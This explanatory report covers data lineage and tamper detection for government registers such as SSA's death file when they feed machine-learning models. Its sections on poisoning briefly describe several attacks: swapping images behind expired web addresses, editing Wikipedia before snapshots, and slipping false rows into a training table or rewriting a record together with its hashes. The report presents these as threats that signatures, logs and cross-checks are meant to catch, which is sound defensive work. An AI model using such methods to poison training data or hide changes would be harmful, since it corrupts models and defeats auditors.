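Record-level lineage takes over a million times as much space as dataset-level lineage, but at 1.4 gigabytes it would still fit on an ordinary phone. If every row goes through the same five steps, the agency can shrink it to about 11 megabytes by describing the steps once and storing only an eight-byte version number with each row. The Numident has nearly 390 million records, according to the Social Security Administration, so its version numbers would take up about 3 gigabytes per copy.

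Some columns, such as the number of earlier claims from the same address, may depend on dozens of other records, and an investigator would want the version number of each. The database must also keep the old versions themselves, because a version number is no help if someone has overwritten the row it refers to. The main expense is probably changing old systems so that they number their versions.

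Dataset-level lineage is easy to record, but it is often too coarse to be useful for a widely used database. If all of an agency's models use the death file, a search for models affected by one false death record will return all of them. Column-level lineage narrows the list to models that use the date of death. That might be enough to decide which models to check first, but unless the lineage also records dataset versions, it cannot show whether a model was trained before or after somebody entered the false date.

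### A mistaken death in PROV

PROV is a general model for describing provenance, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013) sets out the model's terms in a form that software can read. An entity is a thing with some fixed features, such as one version of a record. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

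Lebo and colleagues illustrate the terms with a newspaper chart about crime. They trace the chart back through two activities to a file of crime data, which they attribute only to "government", and go no further. An agency that wants to find poisoned records needs a history that starts much earlier than that file.

Maria and Mario, the twins whose names differ by one letter, can serve as an example. Mario dies, and in February 2026 SSA's software attaches the report of his death to Maria's record. In March a contractor copies the Numident and builds a table from it, and the agency trains a model on the table. Without the opening lines that define the abbreviations, the PROV version might look like this:

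```
:report          a prov:Entity ;
                 prov:wasGeneratedBy     :registration .
:registration    a prov:Activity ;
                 prov:wasAssociatedWith  :funeral-home, :state-registry .

:match           a prov:Activity ;
                 prov:used               :report, :maria-v1, :match-rules-v3 ;
                 prov:wasAssociatedWith  :death-system ;
                 prov:endedAtTime        "2026-02-03T02:14:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .
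:death-system    a prov:SoftwareAgent ;
                 prov:actedOnBehalfOf    :ssa .
:maria-v2        a prov:Entity ;
                 prov:wasGeneratedBy     :match ;
                 prov:wasRevisionOf      :maria-v1 .

:snapshot-march  a prov:Collection ;
                 prov:hadMember          :maria-v2 .
:build-table     a prov:Activity ;
                 prov:used               :snapshot-march, :payments, :label-code-v4 ;
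                 prov:wasAssociatedWith  :contractor .
:table-7         a prov:Entity ;
                 prov:wasGeneratedBy     :build-table .
:train           a prov:Activity ;
                 prov:used               :table-7, :training-code-v2 .
:model-9         a prov:Entity, :Model ;
                 prov:wasGeneratedBy     :train .
```

The names that start with "prov:" are standard terms, and the agency makes up the rest. The first version of Maria's record, `:maria-v1`, lists her as alive. The second, `:maria-v2`, lists Mario's date of death as hers. The snapshot is a collection, PROV's term for an entity made up of other entities, and would have hundreds of millions of records besides Maria's. In practice, the agency would keep the version numbers in a database column instead of writing a line for each record.

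In April Maria goes to an SSA office with her passport, and a technician removes the date of death. The agency adds to the history without deleting anything:

```
:correction      a prov:Activity ;
                 prov:used               :maria-v2, :interview-note ;
                 prov:wasAssociatedWith  :technician ;
                 prov:endedAtTime        "2026-04-14T15:30:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .
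:maria-v3        a prov:Entity ;
                 prov:wasGeneratedBy     :correction ;
                 prov:wasRevisionOf      :maria-v2 .
:maria-v2        prov:wasInvalidatedBy   :correction .
```

PROV also has "qualified" terms that add detail to a link. SSA could use them to record that one person made the correction and another approved it.

### Finding every model trained on the false version

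The agency can now search for the affected models. This query is in SPARQL, the usual query language for data in this form:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?model WHERE {
  ?model     a :Model ;
             (prov:wasGeneratedBy/prov:used)+  ?snapshot .
  ?snapshot  prov:hadMember  :maria-v2 .
}
```

The expression in brackets goes from a thing to the activity that made it, and then to everything that activity used. The plus sign repeats this as often as necessary. Starting at `:model-9`, the search reaches the table, then the March snapshot, and finds the false version of Maria's record there. If the agency later trained another model starting from `:model-9`, the query would find that model too.

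A simpler query would follow every link back from each model and return any model with a path to `:maria-v2`. If the agency also linked each snapshot to its records as inputs, this query would return too many models. The technician used the false version to make the corrected one, so a model trained on the corrected version in May also has a path back to the false one. Asking which snapshot contained the false version avoids the problem if the agency takes each snapshot afresh rather than updating the previous one.

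The same history can reveal other errors. A search for other records changed under `:match-rules-v3` would list people who might have been affected by the same mistake. If the agency suspected the funeral home, it could search for every death the home had reported. Mario's death report led only to a change that SSA has since reversed, so SSA may still be paying him, and his rows in the training table may also be wrong.

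PROV could also expose circular sourcing between SAVE and the Numident. It has a term for an entry's primary source, which is something produced by an agent with direct knowledge of the matter. If SSA's entry for a person's citizenship and the matching entry in SAVE both listed the same naturalisation certificate as their primary source, an official could see that the entries did not independently confirm each other.

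A record's history does not help if an insider can rewrite it along with the record. PROV calls a set of provenance statements with its own author and date a "bundle", but preventing the author from changing a bundle later takes other tools, such as digital signatures and hashes.

### Corrections that reach into the past

In PROV, `:maria-v3` is a revision of `:maria-v2`. The same term would apply if Maria had moved and SSA had updated her address. But her old address was true until she moved, so a model trained on it learned something correct, whereas the date of death was false from the start. In both cases PROV would record when the old version stopped being usable, and someone could easily read 14 April as the date the death stopped being true.

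PROV allows users to add their own terms, so an agency can define separate ones for an update and a correction. The agency also needs two dates for each fact: when it became true and when the database recorded it. For example, after SSA rejected the report of Ginnie's death in 2023, a model trained in 2024 would have learned from a table that listed Ginnie as alive. If an auditor rebuilt that table from today's database, which includes the death, the labels would be different, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the model builder had made a mistake. With both dates, the auditor could build the table as it was in 2024 and again as it should have been.

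SSA's rules let employees correct a mistyped entry without keeping the old version, even though a model builder most needs to see the old value in such cases.

Record linkage also needs details that PROV has no standard terms for. The example shows which program and rules attached Mario's death to Maria, but not how close the match was. Since SSA accepts both exact and near matches, the lineage should include which kind this was, the score and threshold if the software uses them, and the other possible matches, which probably included Mario.

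Failed matches belong in the history as well. A rejected death report changes nobody's record, so a history of changes would not include it. PROV can record that the matching activity used the report, even if the activity produced nothing. The agency could then list every report that led to no update, which SSA's death system did not do when it rejected Ginnie's death report.

### Which standards could an agency use?

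PROV supplies the vocabulary, but an agency also needs software that writes the entries. OpenLineage comes closest to doing this automatically. It is an open standard that data-processing tools use to report what each run of a job read, what it wrote and when it ran, so the entries don't depend on an employee remembering to write them. OpenLineage's *1.53.0* (2026) lists changes for several such tools, including Spark, dbt and Flink.

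Until recently, these reports could produce false links. Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues explain in *Toward More Precise Lineage* that software reading the reports assumed that everything a job read went into everything it wrote. Suppose one nightly job uses 20 state death files to update 20 matching state tables. Only 20 links are real, but the software would infer 400. If Hawaii's file contained a false death report, the agency would suspect all 20 tables.

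OpenLineage already had column-level lineage, which could prevent this, but many tools have information only about which dataset fed which, not about each column. Obuchowski and colleagues proposed letting a tool list the real links at whatever level of detail it has. OpenLineage added this to its specification on 1 September 2026. In an example from OpenLineage's *Lineage Dataset Facet*, a table of active customers comes from a table of raw customer data, and its customer number is copied unchanged from one particular column. The links still end at the column, so the agency would have to track the versions of individual records itself.

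Croissant is a format for describing datasets used in machine learning. MLCommons (2026), the industry group behind it, adopted PROV's terms in version 1.1 in February, so a Croissant file can now describe the history of a dataset, a file or an individual record. The *Croissant Format Specification* also provides for machine-readable conditions of use. More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, have Croissant descriptions, according to the Open Data Institute. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, requires a Croissant file with every dataset submitted to its datasets track and now also asks how the authors made the dataset and what its limits are.

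Croissant's users mostly publish their data. A benefits agency won't publish its training table, but it could still keep a Croissant file alongside the table for its own auditors. The file would describe only the finished table, so the agency would need to collect the earlier history from other systems.

Of these standards, only the American version of DCAT, W3C's vocabulary for data catalogues, was designed specifically for government data. *DCAT-US Schema v3.0* describes this version as the work of the Federal Chief Data Officers Council, together with a committee on statistical methods and the team that runs Data.gov, the government's public data catalogue. *DCAT-US Schema 3.0 Is Published!* gives the schema's publication date as 1 May 2026. Federal agencies must keep comprehensive inventories of their data and submit the descriptions in this format, according to the *DCAT-US v3.0 Schema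 Implementation Guide*.

The rollout is unfinished. The Data.gov team's *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan*, last updated on 17 November 2026, lists support in the government's inventory tool as planned for the winter. Even then, a catalogue entry will mainly help people find a dataset and learn who is responsible for it. SSA could describe the Numident perfectly in DCAT-US without recording anything about Maria. But an accurate inventory would be a real improvement for an agency whose auditors could not get a complete list of its data exchanges.

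Companies wrote another set of standards for the data they buy and sell. The Data & Trust Alliance, a business group, proposed eight standards for whole datasets in November 2023, according to CMS Critic. IBM helped write them and tested them in its own data approval process. The alliance has since passed the work to OASIS, a standards body, where a committee with chairs from Cisco, IBM and Microsoft is developing it. OASIS says the committee's scope extends down to databases, tables and columns.

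In Bobbitt's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, the committee's co-chair lists eight kinds of information: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. These cover the legal basis better than OpenLineage does. But Bobbitt's list of basic fields has no field for the person who approved a change or the training runs that used a dataset.

This standard is still a draft. Bobbitt (2026), in *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0*, asked the committee's eight voting members to approve the text, and six did. Those six worked for Cisco, IBM and a data company called Blue Street Data. None of them worked for a benefits agency, which could have advised on retroactive corrections. The public could then comment until 12 June 2026, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version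 1.0 CSD01* (2026).

Two international standards cover what organisations should manage but let them choose the format of their records. ISO/IEC 5259 is a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and one of its controls calls for a documented process for recording data provenance. An auditor can certify that an agency has such a process, but two certified agencies may be unable to read each other's records automatically.

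SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software. Both can now describe datasets and AI models as components, and RAND's *Data Provenance* includes CycloneDX's machine-learning version among its suggested tools. These formats suit an agency that buys a finished model and wants to know which datasets went into it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also been preparing a draft standard for documenting models and datasets.

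| Standard | What it records | Finest level | Machine-readable? | Main users | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROV | entities, activities and responsible agents | chosen by the user | yes | authors of other standards, such as Croissant | stable since 2013 |
| OpenLineage | inputs, outputs and times of data jobs | column | yes | data-processing tools | version 1.53.0, September 2026 |
| DCAT-US | catalogue descriptions | dataset and its files | yes | US federal agencies | version 3.0, May 2026 |
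| Croissant | structure, history and conditions of use | record | yes | machine-learning researchers | version 1.1, February 2026 |
| OASIS draft | source, lineage, rights and restrictions | column | yes | companies that trade data | comments closed June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | data-quality measures and processes | chosen by the user | no | organisations managing data quality | main parts published in 2024 |
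| ISO/IEC 42001 | the process for recording provenance | chosen by the user | no | organisations seeking certification | published in 2023 |
| SPDX | components of software and AI systems | dataset | yes | software suppliers | dataset profile added in 2024 |
| CycloneDX | components of software and AI systems | dataset | yes | software suppliers | machine-learning support added in 2023 |
| NIST draft | documentation of models and datasets | dataset | not yet settled | none yet | outline issued in 2025 |

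An agency can combine these approaches. It could describe its databases in DCAT-US, record jobs with OpenLineage, keep record versions in the database and use PROV's terms to connect them. If its programmers dislike the notation in the example above, *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (Moreau and Huynh, 2024) describes a version of PROV in JSON, a format that almost all modern software can read. Whichever standards the agency picks, it will probably have to add its own fields for match scores and for the difference between an update and a correction.

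American agencies have been under little pressure to do this. The Data Foundation's *Data Provenance in AI* (2025) describes the lack of a comprehensive provenance framework in the United States as a critical gap, when federal agencies had more than 1,700 uses for AI.

### What SSA's staff wrote down

SSA already requires technicians to record part of this history. Before they remove a mistaken death, they must fill in a form called the Evidence Screen. They enter the reason for the false report and its source, the documents that support removing the death, the proof of identity, and the date of the face-to-face interview. In Maria's case, this form would be the interview note that the technician used.

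Technicians at the Social Security Administration (SSA) often don't document the reasons when they correct a death record. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit released in July, identified 24,219 beneficiaries with at least one incorrect death record between January 2020 and December 2024. The auditors checked a random sample of 175. In 78 cases, or 45 percent, technicians had corrected the record without documenting why SSA had recorded the death, why they removed it, or both. Of those 78 people, 61 had no Evidence Screen and 17 had one that lacked required information, such as whether the cause was a mistake at SSA or a false report from outside.

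Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 52 percent, or about 9,000 to 12,600 people whose records were reactivated without a proper explanation.

The cause seems to be poor instructions. SSA has one policy on what to do if someone listed as dead is alive, and another on how to correct an incorrect death record. Only the second includes the instruction to fill in the Evidence Screen, and the first doesn't refer technicians to the second. The auditors suggested that SSA clarify its policies but made no formal recommendation, and SSA did not comment on their draft. In October, SSA announced that it had stronger controls against mistakes in manual data entry, but it did not describe them. A control that prevents typing errors would not necessarily require anyone to explain a correction.

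In 2025 SSA recorded about 5.6 million deaths and found that 12,504 of those records, or 0.22 percent, were incorrect. The figure includes only the errors that SSA knew about, and it leaves out deaths that SSA missed, such as Mario's. The auditors give no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the 6,000 living immigrants whom SSA listed as dead that April. If it does, they account for about half of the year's known errors.

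For a model builder, the missing explanations matter more than the low error rate. If technicians recorded that 200 false deaths came from one funeral home, SSA could check everything else that home had sent. The auditors similarly say that SSA cannot identify trends in ordinary errors, or their root causes, without recorded reasons.

The gaps would also help a corrupt employee avoid detection. A clerk bribed to delete a genuine death record, to keep a dead man's pension coming, might leave the Evidence Screen blank. That would be a strong warning sign if honest technicians always filled the screen in, but at SSA it would look like about a third of the corrections in the sample.

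Software such as OpenLineage could automatically record that a job changed the date-of-death column, and a versioned database could record whose account removed Maria's date and when. Neither could determine why the technician removed it. SSA could set its software to reject a removal until the technician enters a reason and a source, although a technician in a hurry might just pick the first reason on the list.

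## How can secret changes to records be made detectable?

Some administrators can rewrite both a record and its history. Cryptography can let someone outside the agency detect that something has changed, but it cannot prevent the change.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns any input into 32 bytes, whether it is one row or the whole Numident. The same row always gives the same hash, but changing a birth year from 1953 to 1935 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different row with the same hash, so if a row's hash matches the one an auditor noted last year, the row is the same as it was then.

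However, a hash doesn't show who made it, so an administrator who edits a row can calculate a new hash and store it in place of the old one. A digital signature is harder to replace because making one requires a private key, a number the signer keeps secret. The private key is linked to a public key, a number anyone may have. To sign a death report, a hospital's software hashes the report and combines the hash with the private key. SSA's software could then use the public key to check that the signature matches the report. The check fails if someone altered the report on the way or signed it with a different key.

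The check cannot establish that the report is true. The false death record that Jesse Kipf signed as a doctor would have passed, because the account was real and nobody altered the record afterwards.

When each row is signed separately, an administrator can also delete a row together with its signature, or put back an old version, without being detected. If SSA's software had signed the version of Maria's record that listed her as dead, that signature would still be valid after the correction.

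### One hash for a million records

A hash tree covers all the rows at once, so it can reveal a missing or outdated row. Here is a tree for four rows, in which H stands for the hash of whatever is in the brackets:

```
                 root = H(AB, CD)
                /                \
        AB = H(A, B)          CD = H(C, D)
         /        \            /        \
   A = H(row 1)  B = H(row 2)  C = H(row 3)  D = H(row 4)
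```

A table with one row for each advance DWP pays in nine months would have about 1,048,576 rows (2²⁰). The software hashes every row, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root. This takes about 2.1 million hash calculations, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

An auditor who has only the root can check whether the table contained a particular request. The agency sends the row and the 20 hashes that the auditor can't calculate from it, starting with the hash of the neighbouring row. The auditor hashes the row, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats the process up the tree with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root, the row was in the table. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. Each doubling of the table adds one hash, so the Numident's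 nearly 390 million records would need 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The auditor doesn't have to see anyone else's row. But if a row has few possible values, someone who has its hash could work out the contents by hashing each value until one matched. The agency can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each row before hashing it.

### An administrator edits a row

Suppose a court builds a hash tree over its case records on Friday, signs the root and stores everything in its own database. On Monday a bribed administrator changes one outcome from "guilty" to "dismissed". This changes the row's hash and the 20 hashes above it, including the root, but the administrator can recalculate all 21 in less than a second. If the signing key is on the same server, the administrator can also sign the new root. The table, tree and signature will then all agree, so an auditor who checks them on Tuesday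 will find nothing wrong.

The administrator would fail if the court had sent Friday's root to somebody outside, such as a state auditor. The altered table gives a different root, and there is no practical way to find a false table that gives the original root. The auditor only has to keep the root, which is 32 bytes. To find the changed row, the auditor also needs Friday's backup. Comparing the two trees from the top down shows which half contains the difference at each level, and leads to the altered row in 20 steps. A ministry that has to restore its registers after an attack, as Ukraine's did, could check its backup against a root held elsewhere.

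A working database changes all day, so its root hash on Tuesday will differ from the previous Friday's even if nobody has tampered with it. To make tampering detectable, the agency can build the hash tree over an append-only log, adding an entry for every change and never editing old ones. A short list of hashes can then prove that Tuesday's log starts with exactly the entries that were there on Friday. If an administrator had removed or rewritten one of those entries, the agency could not produce that proof.

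The log has to record every change as it happens, including the insertion and deletion of a false row like the caseworker's, which existed for only two minutes. A tree built over the table each night would miss such a row. The agency also needs to send out roots often, because an administrator can still rewrite any entries made since the last one. One root a minute comes to only 46 kilobytes a day.

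A dishonest agency could keep two logs and send the root of one to its auditor and the root of the other to its model builder. The two recipients can detect this by comparing roots, and publishing each root makes the comparison easy.

### What the security agencies recommend

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends much of this for training data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the guidance with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Its main controls would apply to a file of death records as follows.

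| Control | A change it could expose | A change it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, append-only database of data changes | an administrator erases an old entry | a clerk enters a false death in the usual way |
| Signature on the dataset when it arrives | a contractor edits the file after receiving it | a state employee edits the file before sending it |
| Signature on each revision by the person who made it | someone without a signing key edits a row | an intruder uses a caseworker's key |
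| Check before each training run | someone has altered the stored data without authority | an authorised employee signed false data |

The guidance also calls for quantum-resistant signatures, which an attacker should not be able to forge even with a future quantum computer. If the check before training fails, the agency should abort the run and audit the whole database. This is strict, since a harmless mistake such as an expired certificate could also stop the run, but an agency that retrains a fraud model only occasionally can keep using the old one for a few days. If the model instead reads live records as context for each prediction, there is no training run to abort, so the agency would have to check the rows before each prediction.

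An AI agent that edits files should have its own key instead of using a caseworker's, so that an investigator could find every row the agent changed.

Some of the advice suits web data better than registers. Certain image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the pictures there. The NSA and its partners put the cost of controlling enough of one such collection at as little as $60. They recommend publishing a hash of each picture with the list and discarding any picture that no longer matches. This works because the pictures aren't supposed to change. Rows in a register often need updating, for example when someone moves house, so the agency needs signed revisions to distinguish honest updates from tampering.

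The guidance also suggests trusting a picture's caption only if it appears with the picture on many websites. That does not help verify a recorded death when every agency has copied it from the same report.

Its advice on timing is more useful for a register. Attackers can edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so the guidance proposes taking snapshots in random order, or freezing edits while someone reviews them. Registrars can't stop recording deaths for two weeks to allow such a review, but a model builder could take snapshots without warning, or leave out changes less than a month old so that people have time to complain.

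### Signing the training run

Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane had designed a similar system four years earlier, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). They adapted a method for authenticating news photographs and videos, and added cryptographic hashes to earlier proposals for using provenance to protect machine learning.

In a design called VAMP, the creator of a dataset signs a manifest, a file that describes the data and contains its hashes. Before training, the model builder checks the data, labels and software against their manifests. Afterwards, the builder makes a manifest for the model so users can trace the model back to everything that went into it. The manifests can also go into an append-only ledger, which gives outsiders evidence that nobody has altered them.

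Stokes and colleagues contrast hash checks with statistical methods of detecting poisoned data, which miss some poisoned rows and flag some honest ones. Hash checks avoid both mistakes, but only because detecting whether data has changed since someone signed it is easier than detecting whether it is poisoned. Their design also assumes that the service, the manifest database and every computer's operating system are secure. In a government agency, a corrupt administrator may control some of these.

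Software developers have since built tools that can do parts of this job. The in-toto project provides a format for attestations, which are signed statements about individual steps in making software. An attestation for a training run could state that a particular program read a table with one hash and produced a model with another. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, requires at its higher levels that the build service sign such statements, so the programmer can't forge them. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing finished models.

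Signing a finished model makes later changes to it detectable, but doesn't establish which table the contractor trained it on. For that, the agency needs an attestation of the training step from a computer that the contractor doesn't control. Otherwise the contractor could add 200 false rows, train on the result and sign a statement that it had used the approved table.

### Estonia's registers

Estonia is the best-known example of a government that links its records with hashes. Cyberattacks in 2007 disrupted its public services, and a year later the government began securing some databases with linked timestamps, according to the Scottish Government's *Distributed Ledger Technologies in Public Services*. A PwC report quoted by ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, dates the first production use to 2012, in the register of successions (inheritances).

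The Estonian company Guardtime supplies the system, called KSI. Slides by Guardtime (2019) show that each entry in the succession register includes a scanned document, a description of it and a hash of the previous entry. The register then signs the entry. If someone deleted an entry, the hash in the next one would no longer match anything. Estonia's courts also hash, chain and sign their documents.

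Nortal, an IT company, explains that in healthcare the system secures the logs of what people do with records, not the records themselves. An auditor could rely on such a log to show that a doctor's account changed a diagnosis on a certain day, but the log would not show whether the new diagnosis was right. NJORD Law, an Estonian law firm, lists other users, including the state information authority, which uses the technology to preserve its system logs as evidence.

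*KSI Blockchain*, a page on the government's promotional site e-Estonia, claims that not even the government can manipulate the data and get away with it. That depends on whether people outside the government hold the roots and check them. Guardtime publishes some of its values in newspapers, which makes them very hard to replace. But officials told researchers from P2P Models, a group that studies blockchains, that a handful of trusted computers run the network. Supporters of open blockchains, which anyone can join, object to calling such a system a blockchain.

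Gerard (2017), in *Estonia's smartcard security problem is probably not blockchain-related*, called Estonia's publicity "long on hype, short on detail" and said the blockchain part appeared to be a hash tree. A hash tree is useful whether or not it is called a blockchain. The Belfer Center's *Connected Digital Society* notes that blockchains can help hold institutions to account but do not automatically spread power.

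There is little public evidence that KSI has caught anyone. The Scottish Government report explains what the timestamps are for but gives no example of tampering that they exposed. Perhaps the system deters people, or nobody has tried to get past it. An agency considering a similar system could learn more by having someone secretly change a few rows and measuring how long it takes anyone to notice.

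### Signatures that have to last for decades

Guardtime's approach has an advantage for old records, because checking a KSI timestamp relies on hash functions and the history of published roots. Most digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that somebody may one day learn to solve. In 2090, SSA might need to check a birth record that a hospital signed in 2026. If someone learns in 2040 to calculate the hospital's private key from its public key, they can create a false record dated 2026 with a valid signature, so a genuine signature from 2026 will no longer be convincing by itself.

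This problem became more urgent in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) explained that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer US standards meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

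Second-hand reports collected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) suggest that P-256, a widely used form of elliptic-curve cryptography, is affected. *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting certification authority keys that use P-256 signatures. Google gave no reason. A federal agency that signs its records with P-256 has little to gain by waiting for confirmation, because it must finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 anyway. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order brought that deadline forward from 2035.

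The agency could build one hash tree over all the old records and their signatures, sign the root with a new algorithm and send it to an outside holder. This would show that the old signatures existed by the date the holder received the root, without every hospital having to sign its old reports again. The agency has to do this before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a forgery already in the tree would get the same protection as the genuine records.

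The new algorithms may weaken too. In separate research published on 30 November, Anthropic reported an attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. The attack is not practical, but Otto quotes the company as being "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST told Johnson that it remains confident in its standards. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, another signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected.

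An archive can protect itself by signing each root with two algorithms based on different mathematics. One could be SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are at least 8 kilobytes long, so signing a million rows separately would take about 8 gigabytes, but signing one root a day takes about 3 megabytes a year. The December findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, including SLH-DSA, so hash trees are probably safe as well.

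### Records that were false when signed

People with the necessary access entered the false licence scores in Massachusetts and SSA's dates of death for 6,000 living immigrants. A log would have preserved these entries faithfully, and better algorithms would not have exposed them. The guidance from the NSA and its partners quotes a similar warning that signed descriptions of media cannot by themselves show that the content is true. Signatures would still help after someone discovered a false entry, because an investigator could list everything else signed with the same key.

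Requiring two people to sign an entry makes lying harder if the second person is independent of the first. If one employee in 100 would take a bribe, the chance that two employees picked independently would both take one is one in 10,000. In Massachusetts, however, the second signature might have come from another examiner under the same sergeant. At SSA, Schofield's office had refused to enter the deaths, so software that also required its signature would have blocked the entries unless the agency's leaders changed the rule or gave someone else a key. An append-only log could at least have recorded either action.

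Requiring a second signature on every change would take a lot of staff time. At two minutes each, checking the 5.6 million deaths that SSA recorded in 2025 a second time would take about 187,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 full-time employees. Checking only the corrections to that year's known errors would take about 417 hours. It makes more sense to require two signatures only for corrections, other manual changes and bulk updates. For a bulk update, the second person should look up a random sample before signing, as Schofield and a colleague did with DHS's second list.

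Signing data at the point of capture can prevent changes on the way to the agency. Stokes and colleagues describe a project in which secure hardware in a camera protects a picture from the moment someone takes it. A hospital could likewise sign a death report before sending it to the state. If a state clerk then misspelled the name to stop SSA's software from matching it, the signature check would fail.

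Signing at capture works best for measurements, because a camera records the light that reaches it, while a hospital employee can type anything. In Massachusetts, a tracker in the test lorry could have signed a record of each driving test, making it harder to pass an applicant who had never left the car park. It could not have shown who was driving. No device measures a death, but a registry could require separate signatures from a doctor and a funeral home. Kipf would then have needed a second stolen account or a dishonest funeral director.

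## How are poisoned records found?

Signatures and logs cannot expose a record that was already false when somebody signed it, so an agency has to compare the record with other information, such as another register, the usual habits of the person who entered it, or the other rows in the table. It can also test whether a model works better without the record.

### Two records of one traffic stop

Comparing records with an independent register is usually the cheapest way to find poisoned ones, because both registers already exist. The best-documented example is in Connecticut, where police must report details of the drivers they stop, including race, to a database that analysts use to look for racial profiling. If a state trooper writes a ticket, the court system also gets a record, so the same stop should appear in both places.

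In 2018 Connecticut State Police commanders discovered that several troopers had created hundreds of fake tickets to appear more productive, according to Connecticut Public's *Feds close investigation into CT state police ticketing scandal* (2024). After Hearst Connecticut Media revealed this, the Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which analyses the state's traffic-stop data, audited the records. For each stop that had supposedly ended in a ticket, the auditors looked for the ticket in the court system's files. They called a stop record with no matching ticket "overreported" and a ticket with no matching stop record "underreported".

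The audit found at least 26,000 overreported records from 2014 to 2021 (3.2 percent of the total) and at least 16,000 underreported records from 2015 to 2021 (2.4 percent), according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023). The 26,000 figure includes only records the auditors thought very likely to be false, and the number of overreported records could have been as high as about 58,500.

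The range is wide partly because matching can go wrong here, as it did at SSA. If a trooper mistyped a badge number, a genuine ticket and its genuine stop record could fail to match, and the audit might then count one error of each kind. A looser rule would pair them, but it might also pair an invented stop with another driver's ticket.

Lamont hired Deirdre Daly, a former US attorney, to find out how much of this was deliberate. Daly's team read internal emails, interviewed officers, and concluded that 74 of the 81 active officers identified in the audit had probably not committed intentional misconduct, according to CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024). The team found no evidence that anyone had meant to skew the racial-profiling data. It blamed many of the problems on poor training and leadership failures, Insurance Journal (2024) reports.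 Daly referred the other seven officers to internal affairs because they seemed to have reported more stops than they had made. The team had no proof of misconduct but could not explain the extra records.

Connecticut Public (2024) reports that Ken Barone, who led the audit, replied that some officers with discrepancies had retired before the auditors could include them. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation that summer without charging anyone. Lamont then said that "perhaps six or seven troopers" had falsified records, a firmer conclusion than Daly's. As of August 2024, the seven were still waiting for the results of an internal review.

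The figure of 74 out of 81 is a count of officers, so it does not show what share of the 26,000 records was invented. A few officers could have produced a large part of them. Learning that most of the officers were careless rather than dishonest would not reassure a model builder much, because a record of a stop that never happened does the same damage in a training table either way.

The courts already had the tickets, so the police could have made this comparison every month from 2014. It reveals added and missing rows, but it cannot check columns that the court's files lack, or stops that ended in a warning, because those produce no ticket. The two registers must also be independent, so agencies that all copy their dates of death from SSA cannot check them against one another. SSA receives both death and wage records, so it could have better tested its 6,000 false deaths by looking for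 wages that employers reported for work done after the supposed date of death. This would have missed anyone without a job, but even a few hundred wage earners on the list would have been hard to explain.

### Rules and audit logs

Rule checks test records against fixed limits, without a second register. Software can reject a date of death that comes before the date of birth, or a payment larger than the law allows. These checks take almost no computing power and catch typing errors and clumsy attacks, but anyone who knows the form can enter false values that stay within the limits.

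False records are less likely to satisfy rules that compare several records. For example, a court could list every guilty plea entered for a day when the case had no hearing. This might have exposed some of the pleas that Jose Lopez invented in Orange County. The NSA and its partners also recommend searching for near-duplicates, which are records that differ only in details such as formatting or an abbreviation. An exact-duplicate search, like the one proposed for tabular foundation models, would miss these.

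An audit log lists who changed each record and when, so an agency can check the editor's behaviour as well as the value entered. A burst of edits, such as SSA's 6,000 false deaths, is easy to find. The login Jesse Kipf stole in Hawaii belonged to a doctor who had left a hospital job in 2021. If nobody had used the account since then, its first death certificate in over a year would have been a good reason to call the doctor.

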